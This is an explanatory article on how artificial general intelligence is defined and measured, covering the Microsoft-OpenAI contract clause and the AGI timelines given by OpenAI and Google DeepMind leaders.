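# Artificial general intelligence: what the large technology companies are aiming for, when it might arrive, and what it would change in everyday life

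## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning and learning. Researchers have used the term since the early 2000s, and several of the largest technology companies now name AGI, or something beyond it, as their goal. They disagree on what would count as AGI. Some define it by the paid work a system can do, some by its mental abilities, and some by how efficiently it learns, so a system can meet one definition years before it meets another.

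Most of the current argument concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models by having them repeatedly predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), predicting well requires knowledge as well as grammar. To complete the sentence "The capital of Peru is", a model needs a fact about Peru, and training on billions of such predictions gives it a great deal of knowledge about the world. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models.

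An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software and tools, with little instruction. When asked about a holiday, a plain chatbot writes an itinerary, while an agent opens the airline's website, compares fares and books the seats. The software that gives a model its tools and memory is called a harness, and it makes the model itself harder to judge. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that crediting a model with what its harness adds is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were handed a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, because that is what people will use. Such tests are usually benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which let researchers compare AI systems with one another or with people.

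### Narrow and general AI

For most of the field's history, each AI system did one thing. IBM's Deep Blue played chess. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment, and SYSTRAN translated text. Banks still use narrow systems to detect card fraud, and email providers use them to filter spam. None of these programs can do a job other than its own, whereas a general system accepts open-ended requests, including ones its engineers never thought of.

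A system's breadth, or how many kinds of task it can do, is separate from its level, or how well it does them. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which is far better than any human at arithmetic but useless for everything else. The first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any subject. Many disagreements about AGI arise because one person is talking about breadth and the other about level.

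### Where the term came from

The phrase has two independent origins. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used it first, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud worried mainly about molecular manufacturing, in which machines build copies of themselves and then build weapons, but saw AI as a second route to the same danger. People limit what a military economy can do because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, and replacing them would remove those limits. Gubrud therefore defined AGI by what it could replace: systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The definition did not require such systems to be conscious.

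Nobody in the group that made the term popular knew of this paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in "2002 or so" on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He knew their provisional title, "Real AI", would cause trouble, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001. The editors had also considered "strong AI", but they disliked the implication that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used the phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel was not entirely happy with "Artificial General Intelligence" either, because no real system will ever be totally general; each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

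A small group outside the mainstream took up the name. AI had gone through one of its periodic slumps in the 1990s, and Goertzel told Musser that colleagues then regarded anyone who talked of building thinking machines as a "nutcase". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal when projects like Deep Blue were drawing effort into single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as an insult. She thought it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on narrow problems, although some of the narrow work, including game-playing, later helped advance the whole field.

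### Three families of definition

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which in its 2018 charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on the work a system can do, regardless of how it thinks or learns. Read literally, it includes nursing, plumbing and cooking, but most people now leave physical labour out. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, and that AGI came to mean doing what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

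Some economic definitions are based on financial results rather than the work a system can do. *AGI*, an overview by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists two: a system that generates $100 billion in profits, and one that brings about 10% growth in world GDP. Figures like these can be checked, but they depend on customers, regulators and competitors as well as on the system itself. A very capable system that nobody had yet put to use would not meet either definition.

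Cognitive definitions compare a system's mental abilities with those of people. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, commonly defines AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, 2025). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory, sets a stricter test. He requires a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", including creativity and long-term planning (Business Standard, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He stressed the word "all" in an interview with the newsletter Big Technology.

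The choice between "most" and "all" matters a great deal because current systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In February 2026, Hassabis gave the example of systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still fail at elementary problems phrased in certain ways. A system with a few such weaknesses can qualify as AGI if the definition says "most" tasks, but even one rules it out if the definition says "all". Legg has tried to accommodate both definitions with a scale, which The Decoder describes in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI would handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI would cover the whole human range, including devising new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

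Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. Different problems require different abilities, and strength in one can come with weakness in another. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, and for related reasons are poor long-term planners. This is a good reason not to treat human intelligence as a single quantity, but it is a weaker objection to definitions that list abilities and compare them one at a time, as Burnell and colleagues do with ten of them.

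The learning definition comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who proposed it in 2019. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, which presents the benchmarks that grew out of his proposal, describes AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". Chollet's formal version defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows (its priors) and what it has seen of a task (its experience) into new skill, across a range of tasks and allowing for how unfamiliar each one is. Suppose two students get the same mark in an exam, one after ten practice questions and the other after ten thousand. They have equal skill, but on Chollet's account the first is much more intelligent.

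ARC Prize rejects the economic definition because, with enough training data, a developer can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task, and the result reveals little about how the system would handle an unknown one. In principle, a company could train a system on millions of worked examples for every office job and meet OpenAI's definition, even if the system could not do a new kind of job. Whether that should disqualify it depends on what the term is used for. An employer deciding whom to hire may not care how the system acquired its skill, but the distinction matters to someone wondering whether AI will make discoveries that nobody has prepared it for.

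### Were language models already general in 2023?

Agüera y Arcas, a computer scientist at Google, and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, used the distinction between breadth and level to argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the chatbots of the day had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They granted that these systems invented court cases, reproduced biases from their training data and got simple sums wrong. But they argued that earlier AI, even when it handled several tasks, was limited to those its engineers had foreseen, while a language model could competently perform a new task that a user described or illustrated with a few examples. They considered this ability, called in-context learning, especially important because it extends the range of possible tasks from whatever was in the training data to whatever a person can put into words.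 They added that the models were also general in the topics they covered, the kinds of task they performed, the languages they used and the media they could process.

They drew a comparison with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, but unlike its predecessors, it could be programmed for different purposes. Agüera y Arcas has since suggested to Musser that training on text has this effect because language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to much broader abilities. Musser points out that people do not work like this, since someone who has lost their speech through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. In language models, linguistic and reasoning abilities are harder to separate. Johnson, writing for the University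 of California, reports that four academics at its San Diego campus have also argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived.

Whether GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, counts as AGI depends on the definition, even when no one disputes the facts about the model. By the standard of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, it is plainly AGI, since it does what the models of 2023 did and does it better. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety used a cognitive definition, which covers ten areas of ability and takes a well-educated adult as the benchmark. GPT-5 scored 57% (Fortune, 2026), so it falls short of AGI by that definition.

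Critics answered the 2023 essay within days. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed it in a long line of premature announcements going back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer. That record is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether a particular system is AGI. Marcus's deeper objection is that the models learn to sound human without understanding what they are saying, and that reliable intelligence needs explicit machinery for manipulating symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had quoted this objection in their essay and answered it. They argued that if a system passes a well-constructed test, it doesn't matter how its makers built it, and that anyone who thinks the test is too easy should write a better one.

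That reply works less well against Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, he said, yet it would learn and reason better. The speed of learning is an ability that testers can measure, not just a matter of how a system is built. It also matters wherever examples are scarce, as with a new disease or an employee's first week in an unusual job. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on Chollet's benchmark, supports Bach's side. It found that the reasoning of frontier models was still fundamentally limited by the knowledge their training had covered.

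In-context learning is a partial answer, since a model that picks up a task from two examples is learning quickly. But it doesn't retain what it picks up, because developers freeze the model after training, before they release it. Hassabis counts the lack of continual learning, the lasting kind people do on the job, among the main things that separate current systems from AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig still have the stronger argument on breadth, which neither Bach's objection nor Hassabis's challenges. Whether breadth alone is enough to call a system AGI depends on how the term is defined.

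### From AGI to superintelligence

Superintelligence would far exceed any human's abilities, whereas AGI is measured against an ordinary or expert human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), writing in the same year as Gubrud, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. The early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Gubrud had already argued that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a machine that merely equalled a human mind would not tire, would have direct access to databases and calculating hardware, and could be copied as fast as factories could build it, without a twenty-year education for each copy.

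In everyday use, people often confuse the two ideas. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or something about consciousness. Some definitions have also moved closer to superintelligence. A list compiled by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) includes a second definition from OpenAI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a much higher standard than outperforming humans at most paid work. METR reserves the term for AI that can take over nearly all work other than physical labour, do it as well as an expert, and carry out complicated projects over several months. Such a system would have a wider range of expertise than any individual human, since no one is an expert in law, medicine and engineering at once.

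Toner argues that the term "AGI" lost its usefulness as AI advanced. In the early 2000s, AI was so far from any version of AGI that a vague term did no harm. It still distinguished the goal from narrow systems such as spam filters and chess programs. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was general in a way that no earlier AI had been, though well below human level in most respects. People kept using "AGI" for something dramatic that had yet to happen. Because AI was now largely general, they raised the standard for AGI, mostly by expecting a higher level of ability.

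Under Hassabis's definition, a system becomes AGI only when its weakest ability reaches the human level. Because AI abilities are uneven, its strongest abilities will by then be far above that level, unless they stop improving in the meantime. The first system to qualify would therefore look like a superintelligence to anyone who used it for what it did best.

There is also pressure to loosen the definition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that the field has already "whooshed by" AGI on its way to superintelligence. When Big Technology put this to Hassabis, he flatly rejected it and said that AGI should not become a marketing term. In September 2026, just before Musser wrote, OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Toner would rather drop the term and have people name the milestone they mean. Two of her suggestions are AI that carries out AI research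 without human help, which could set off very rapid further progress, and AI as adaptable as a person, which could permanently put a great many people out of work.

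## How could anyone tell whether a system is AGI?

Even with a definition of AGI, an evaluator has to choose the tasks and the people to compare the system with, and decide how to combine the results. Each choice can change whether the system counts as AGI. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to test systems against cognitive definitions. OpenAI and Microsoft faced the same problem with an economic definition, because from 2019 Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

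### Levels in place of a finishing line

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, was an early attempt to answer this question. It classifies systems as narrow or general and rates their performance on several levels, most of which are defined by comparison with skilled adults. An "emerging" system is roughly as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the top tenth, a "virtuoso" one reaches the top hundredth, and a "superhuman" one beats everybody. The best chess programs are superhuman but narrow. The paper classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as general and emerging.

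The grid made some of that year's arguments unnecessary. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had called the chatbots general and Marcus had called them unreliable, but a system classed as "emerging AGI" can be both. Burnell and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory, say the framework treats intelligence as a continuous quantity with many dimensions, so a system can make progress without crossing any single threshold.

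The grid lacked a list of tasks. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd finds its requirement that AGI handle "a wide range" of tasks vague. This is a serious gap because today's systems are much better at some tasks than others. An evaluator who picked mathematics and translation would place a current model several rows higher than one who picked tasks that depend on remembering what happened last week.

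### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult on a list of abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence. For more than a century, psychologists have given people large batteries of mental tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on history tests, which suggests that both draw on one broader ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory organises the results into a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians use follow this theory.

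The team adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth 10% of the total score, so a score of 100% means AGI. They divided each 10% among narrower abilities and tested two OpenAI models.

| Ability | What the tasks involve | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
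| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from one day to the next | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
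| Visual processing | Recognising, producing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, simple sums, reaction times | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks that GPT-5 failed are easy for people. It got full marks for transcribing speech but none for tasks such as judging whether two made-up words rhyme. It recalled ideas fluently but got none of the four points for avoiding invented answers. One sample question for this skill asks about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. Both models scored zero on all the storage tasks, which include repeating a grocery list from earlier and naming a person met the day before.

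The total depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them all equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other schemes would be reasonable. Counting only the first four rows of the table would give GPT-5 90%. The team also left out physical skills, and the sample questions are specific to English. A system with a low total could still be dangerous, since they note that an AI able to design a pandemic virus or run a cyberattack on a power grid could arrive before AGI.

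The team describes the tasks and gives examples instead of publishing a fixed set of questions, because developers sometimes train their models on material very close to a well-known test. That raises the score without improving the ability. Evaluators use the best tests available at the time and can reword questions. This should keep the definition usable for longer than an ordinary benchmark. But two careful graders may arrive at different totals, and a reader has to judge whose marking was fair.

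Tests designed for people can go wrong when a machine takes them. Psychologists can usually assume that a person sees the page properly, but a model may not. GPT-5 lost some of its reasoning points on induction, the ability to find the rule behind a pattern, which psychologists often test with pictures. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on one such test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, when they received the puzzles as text. With the text version, they beat most people. The essay also describes an engineer who enlarged some visual puzzles without changing their logic and saw the models' results drop sharply. GPT-5 may therefore have lost some of its reasoning points because of poor vision.

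Examiners can also assume a good deal about the abilities they don't test in people. Someone who can do calculus will almost certainly remember this morning's conversation, so there is no need to test for it. GPT-5, however, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. For such a system, strong results on some tests are poor evidence about others, which is the best argument for testing the abilities separately, as Hendrycks's team does.

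They also warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store memories can keep a long record of the conversation in its working memory, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would presumably reply that only the result matters, but the team objects partly because the results can suffer. They say that keeping everything in working memory takes a lot of computation and fails when a job needs days or weeks of accumulated context. A test that lasted several weeks would show whether the workaround was good enough.

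The 57% score measures GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced, so it doesn't show how far current models are from AGI. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, with a breakthrough needed only for storage. In October 2025 he estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When the Khoja and Hiscott essay was later reposted, he added that the latest models had made him more confident in that forecast, but he gave no new score.

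### What an average can hide

A system could score 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth and still average 81%, which sounds close to AGI. If the tenth ability is long-term memory storage, the system would be like an excellent employee who arrives each morning with no memory of having worked there before. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a high total could hide a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

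Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to repair the total itself. An ordinary average lets a surplus in one ability pay for a shortage in another. The generalised mean is a family of averages in which an evaluator can choose how much of this to allow:

AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, each out of 100, and p is the setting. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. When p is 0, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

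If the weakest ability in the example scores 10% instead of zero, the ordinary average is 82%, the geometric mean is about 72% and the harmonic mean is 50%. With the weakest ability at zero, the ordinary average is still 81%, but the geometric mean is zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

No value of p is obviously the right one, so Fourati takes the average result over all values from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (The calculation starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, a point above the figure in the current version of the definition.)

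These formulas are very sensitive to small changes near zero. Both models scored zero for storage, so their geometric means should be exactly zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. That result depends heavily on the number chosen. In the example above, raising the weakest ability from 0 to 1 out of 100 lifts the geometric mean from zero to 57%. A grader who detects a faint trace of memory and one who detects none would therefore report very different results for nearly the same system.

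Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of a human profile are different quantities and can be close by chance. The stronger argument is that abilities depend on one another. In people, poor working memory holds back reasoning and learning. Fourati expects the same of machines, so a system without durable memory would fail at many jobs for which it has every other skill.

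The choice of average doesn't change whether a system counts as AGI, because every version of the formula reaches 100% only when all ten abilities do. It does change how far from AGI a system appears to be, which affects what people conclude about timing. GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI on the ordinary average and less than a quarter of the way on Fourati's. Neither number estimates the work remaining. If a developer raised GPT-5's storage score from zero to 30% and changed nothing else, the ordinary average would rise by three points, while the geometric mean would rise to more than 50%.

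### Comparing a system with a sample of people

A "well-educated adult" is a hypothetical person, and Burnell and colleagues argue that existing tests of AGI lack robust comparisons with real people. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, would measure people and machines on the same tasks.

It starts from ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking, including how likely it is to be wrong. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Much of this list overlaps with the one Hendrycks's team used, but it leaves out speed, which was worth a tenth of their total. Burnell's team would record speed separately because it depends partly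 on hardware and network connections.

In the first of three steps, evaluators would give the system many tasks for each faculty, varying in format and difficulty. They would keep the tasks private so that no developer could train a model on the answers, and an independent party would audit both the tasks and the results. The auditor's independence matters when the company proposing the test also builds the systems being tested.

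The evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large group of people. The group should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States). For each of the ten faculties, the evaluators calculate the percentage of the group that the system beats. They don't combine these percentiles into a total, so a gap in memory, for example, stays visible.

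The framework has no pass mark. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real situations. Most people would not meet that standard, because half of the group falls below the median on any one faculty, and more than half will fall below it on at least one of the ten. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty could match almost anyone in the group. The team would still want further checks, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. A few thousand ordinary adults will include hardly any composers or theoretical physicists, whose work is part of what Legg means by full AGI.

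Burnell's team would test the whole system, including the harness (the software around the model), because that is what people will use. Companies also often keep the inner workings of their products secret, and it may not be possible to separate the parts.

Tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. Giving the human participants a search engine as well makes the comparison fair, but the test then measures how well both groups search rather than what they remember. Burnell and colleagues have no general solution and say that evaluators must decide test by test. Hendrycks's team would treat the search engine as a contortion that hides a weakness. The same model could qualify as AGI with one harness (the software around it) and fail with another, so a claim that a model is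 AGI is incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

So far this is a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of invented systems. Good tests already exist for some faculties, but the team found large gaps for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Learning does have a dedicated benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series that grew out of Chollet's definition. Many of the better tests are public, so developers may have trained their systems on them. The same system can also get very different results when it repeats a task, so a single run is weak evidence of its ability.

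Researchers also don't know how well a profile would predict performance at work. A system that cannot plan will presumably struggle with long projects, but they haven't yet measured how closely each faculty relates to practical tasks. Burnell's team therefore wants evaluators to test finished systems on real work too, as the Remote Labor Index does by giving AI agents paid freelance projects.

### A test written into a contract

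In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced that in return it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, but that the deal would exclude AGI itself. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), its definition of AGI repeated the one in OpenAI's charter almost word for word. The 2019 announcement had set a much higher standard, requiring a system to master more fields than any one human and reach the level of a world expert in them.

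OpenAI's own board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Fortune (2024) pointed out how much this favoured OpenAI, since Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not apply to such a system. VentureBeat asked what it meant for half a dozen people to decide this, in effect for the whole world. They had little to guide them. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* lists some questions the definition left open, such as how to value many kinds of work and whether anyone could measure a system's performance before businesses used it.

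Under a later agreement, from 2023, OpenAI would reportedly achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in all. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this definition to a December 2024 report by the technology publication The Information, which drew on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to The Decoder, the profit threshold was in addition to the requirement to outperform people at most valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

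The threshold is a strange measure of intelligence because, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe, the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. It is easier to understand as a contract term, since it meant Microsoft could not lose its rights until OpenAI was able to pay its early investors everything it owed them.

Evidence from the trial shows that such a figure can change for purely financial reasons. According to California Insider, a Microsoft board memo from January 2023 put the company's target return at $92 billion, rising with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. The memo does not present that sum as the AGI threshold. But if the threshold did depend on what investors were owed, it would have risen every year regardless of any change in the technology.

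By 2025 the clause had become an obstacle for both companies. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, but Microsoft withheld its approval because, according to a report that The Decoder summarised, it wanted the clause removed. Fortune (2025) noted when they settled that October that Microsoft had reportedly feared OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

The settlement (OpenAI, 2025) moved the final decision from OpenAI to an independent panel of experts, which would have to verify any declaration of AGI. It also reduced the consequences of a declaration by letting Microsoft keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. A verified declaration would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's access to confidential research methods if that had not already lapsed in 2030. A panel has less reason to favour one side than a company's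 own board does, but it still needs a standard to apply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. In February 2026 the two companies said jointly that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but they explained neither.

Two months later the two companies changed the terms again. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence for models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded that the clause no longer applied. They are clearly right about the payments, but the announcement doesn't make clear what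 happened to the separate condition on research methods. By the time OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived, its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether it had.

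## What have the large companies said they are building, and by when?

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave both companies a financial reason to care exactly when AGI arrived. Most other corporate statements about AGI carry no penalty if they turn out to be wrong. They appear in mission statements, chief executives' essays, interviews and conference speeches. The developers also use different names for the goal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind call it AGI, Anthropic prefers "powerful AI", and Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba talk about various kinds of superintelligence.

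### OpenAI and the promise to stop competing

OpenAI was a small non-profit when it published its charter in 2018. Its economic definition of AGI comes from the charter, which sets no date for achieving it. Much of the charter is about the company's obligations to everyone else. OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to prevent uses of AGI that would harm people or unduly concentrate power.

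OpenAI also promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would turn into a race, with no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In a later statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited this promise and a cap on its shareholders' returns as ways of keeping its incentives in line with a good outcome. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

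The promise is missing from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which now sets out how OpenAI works. It lists five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The charter used the abbreviation "AGI" a dozen times. Altman uses it twice, once to restate the mission and once in a passing reference to "other AGI efforts". He comes closest to the old promise when he says he expects OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments, international agencies and those other efforts to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This commits OpenAI to cooperate at times, but it doesn't specify when, or require the company to step aside for anyone. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais) notes that Altman instead acknowledges how much larger OpenAI has become and pledges to be open about changes to its principles.

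OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, and the charter was still on its website in June 2026. But keeping it would now cost far more. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), which summarises TIME's interviews with OpenAI's leaders that August, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $40 billion and its rival Anthropic's at more than $65 billion. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The two-year condition could also be met soon, since the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both given dates within two or three years. OpenAI could still argue that no rival is ahead of it, or that none is careful enough to deserve its help, and only OpenAI gets to decide.

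What OpenAI's leaders said during the rest of 2026 doesn't support Desmarais's reading of the new principles as a sign that the company is less concerned with AGI than it used to be. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in an interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text-based models were "going to go to AGI", that OpenAI was 70% to 80% of the way there, and that AGI would arrive within a couple of years. By AGI he meant AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer, though it would still be much better at some than at others.

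In August Altman told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of 2026. Mark Chen, who runs the company's research, put OpenAI's progress toward AGI at about 80%. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) notes that Chen's figure was an internal estimate and that there is no agreed scale for measuring such progress. Brockman had given almost the same figure four months earlier, when OpenAI's models were one generation behind.

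Altman has also given dates for what comes after AGI. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them (Hindustan Times, *Couple of years away from superintelligence*). The second claim has a clear deadline, but there is no unit for measuring intellectual capacity. His most recent forecast, made at an Amazon conference on 1 December, is vaguer still. He said that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known in the universe and that expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance': OpenAI's Sam Altman*.

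### Google DeepMind's moving date

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 with a two-step business plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The first step meant building AGI, as Hassabis explained at Stanford in a conversation that McDowell (2026) introduced and published. Google bought the company in 2014. Hassabis has given public estimates of when AGI will arrive for several years, and his view has changed over that time.

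In May 2023 he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", as Fortune (2023) reported. In early 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. By December he was saying five to ten years, a range he repeated at Davos in January 2026. At Stanford in May he said 2030, plus or minus a year, and that month he told Axios that 2029 was possible. Later in 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that AGI was two to three years off. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* describes his estimates as increasingly aggressive. They did become so during 2026, but the latest is roughly the same as his estimate from early 2025.

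Hassabis changed his position most sharply, between January and May 2026. Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* compares the two statements. In January, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, saying they could solve mathematical problems that others had posed but could not come up with a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. Marcus agrees with the January statement and expects no AGI this decade. In February, Hassabis was still questioning whether existing designs could reach AGI at all. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that by May he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path, and that he pointed to the progress of agents.

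Hassabis's definition may also have changed a little. In January he wanted AGI to include physical intelligence, such as an athlete's control of the body, and he thought robotics was a long way from that. In his July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he defined AGI by cognitive capabilities alone and put it "only a few short years away". The essay doesn't mention athletes or robots. Hassabis hasn't said he dropped the physical requirement, but an earlier date is easier to defend without it.

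Hassabis has kept one demanding test, which Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls the "Einstein Test". Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Every current model has been trained on text about general relativity, so its ability to explain the theory doesn't show that it could have invented it. The test would be hard to run because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, and a failure might only show that the system had too little training data. It is also much harder than anything in the ten-ability profile that Hendrycks and colleagues use, since hardly any person could pass it and a system that could do every office job might still fail.

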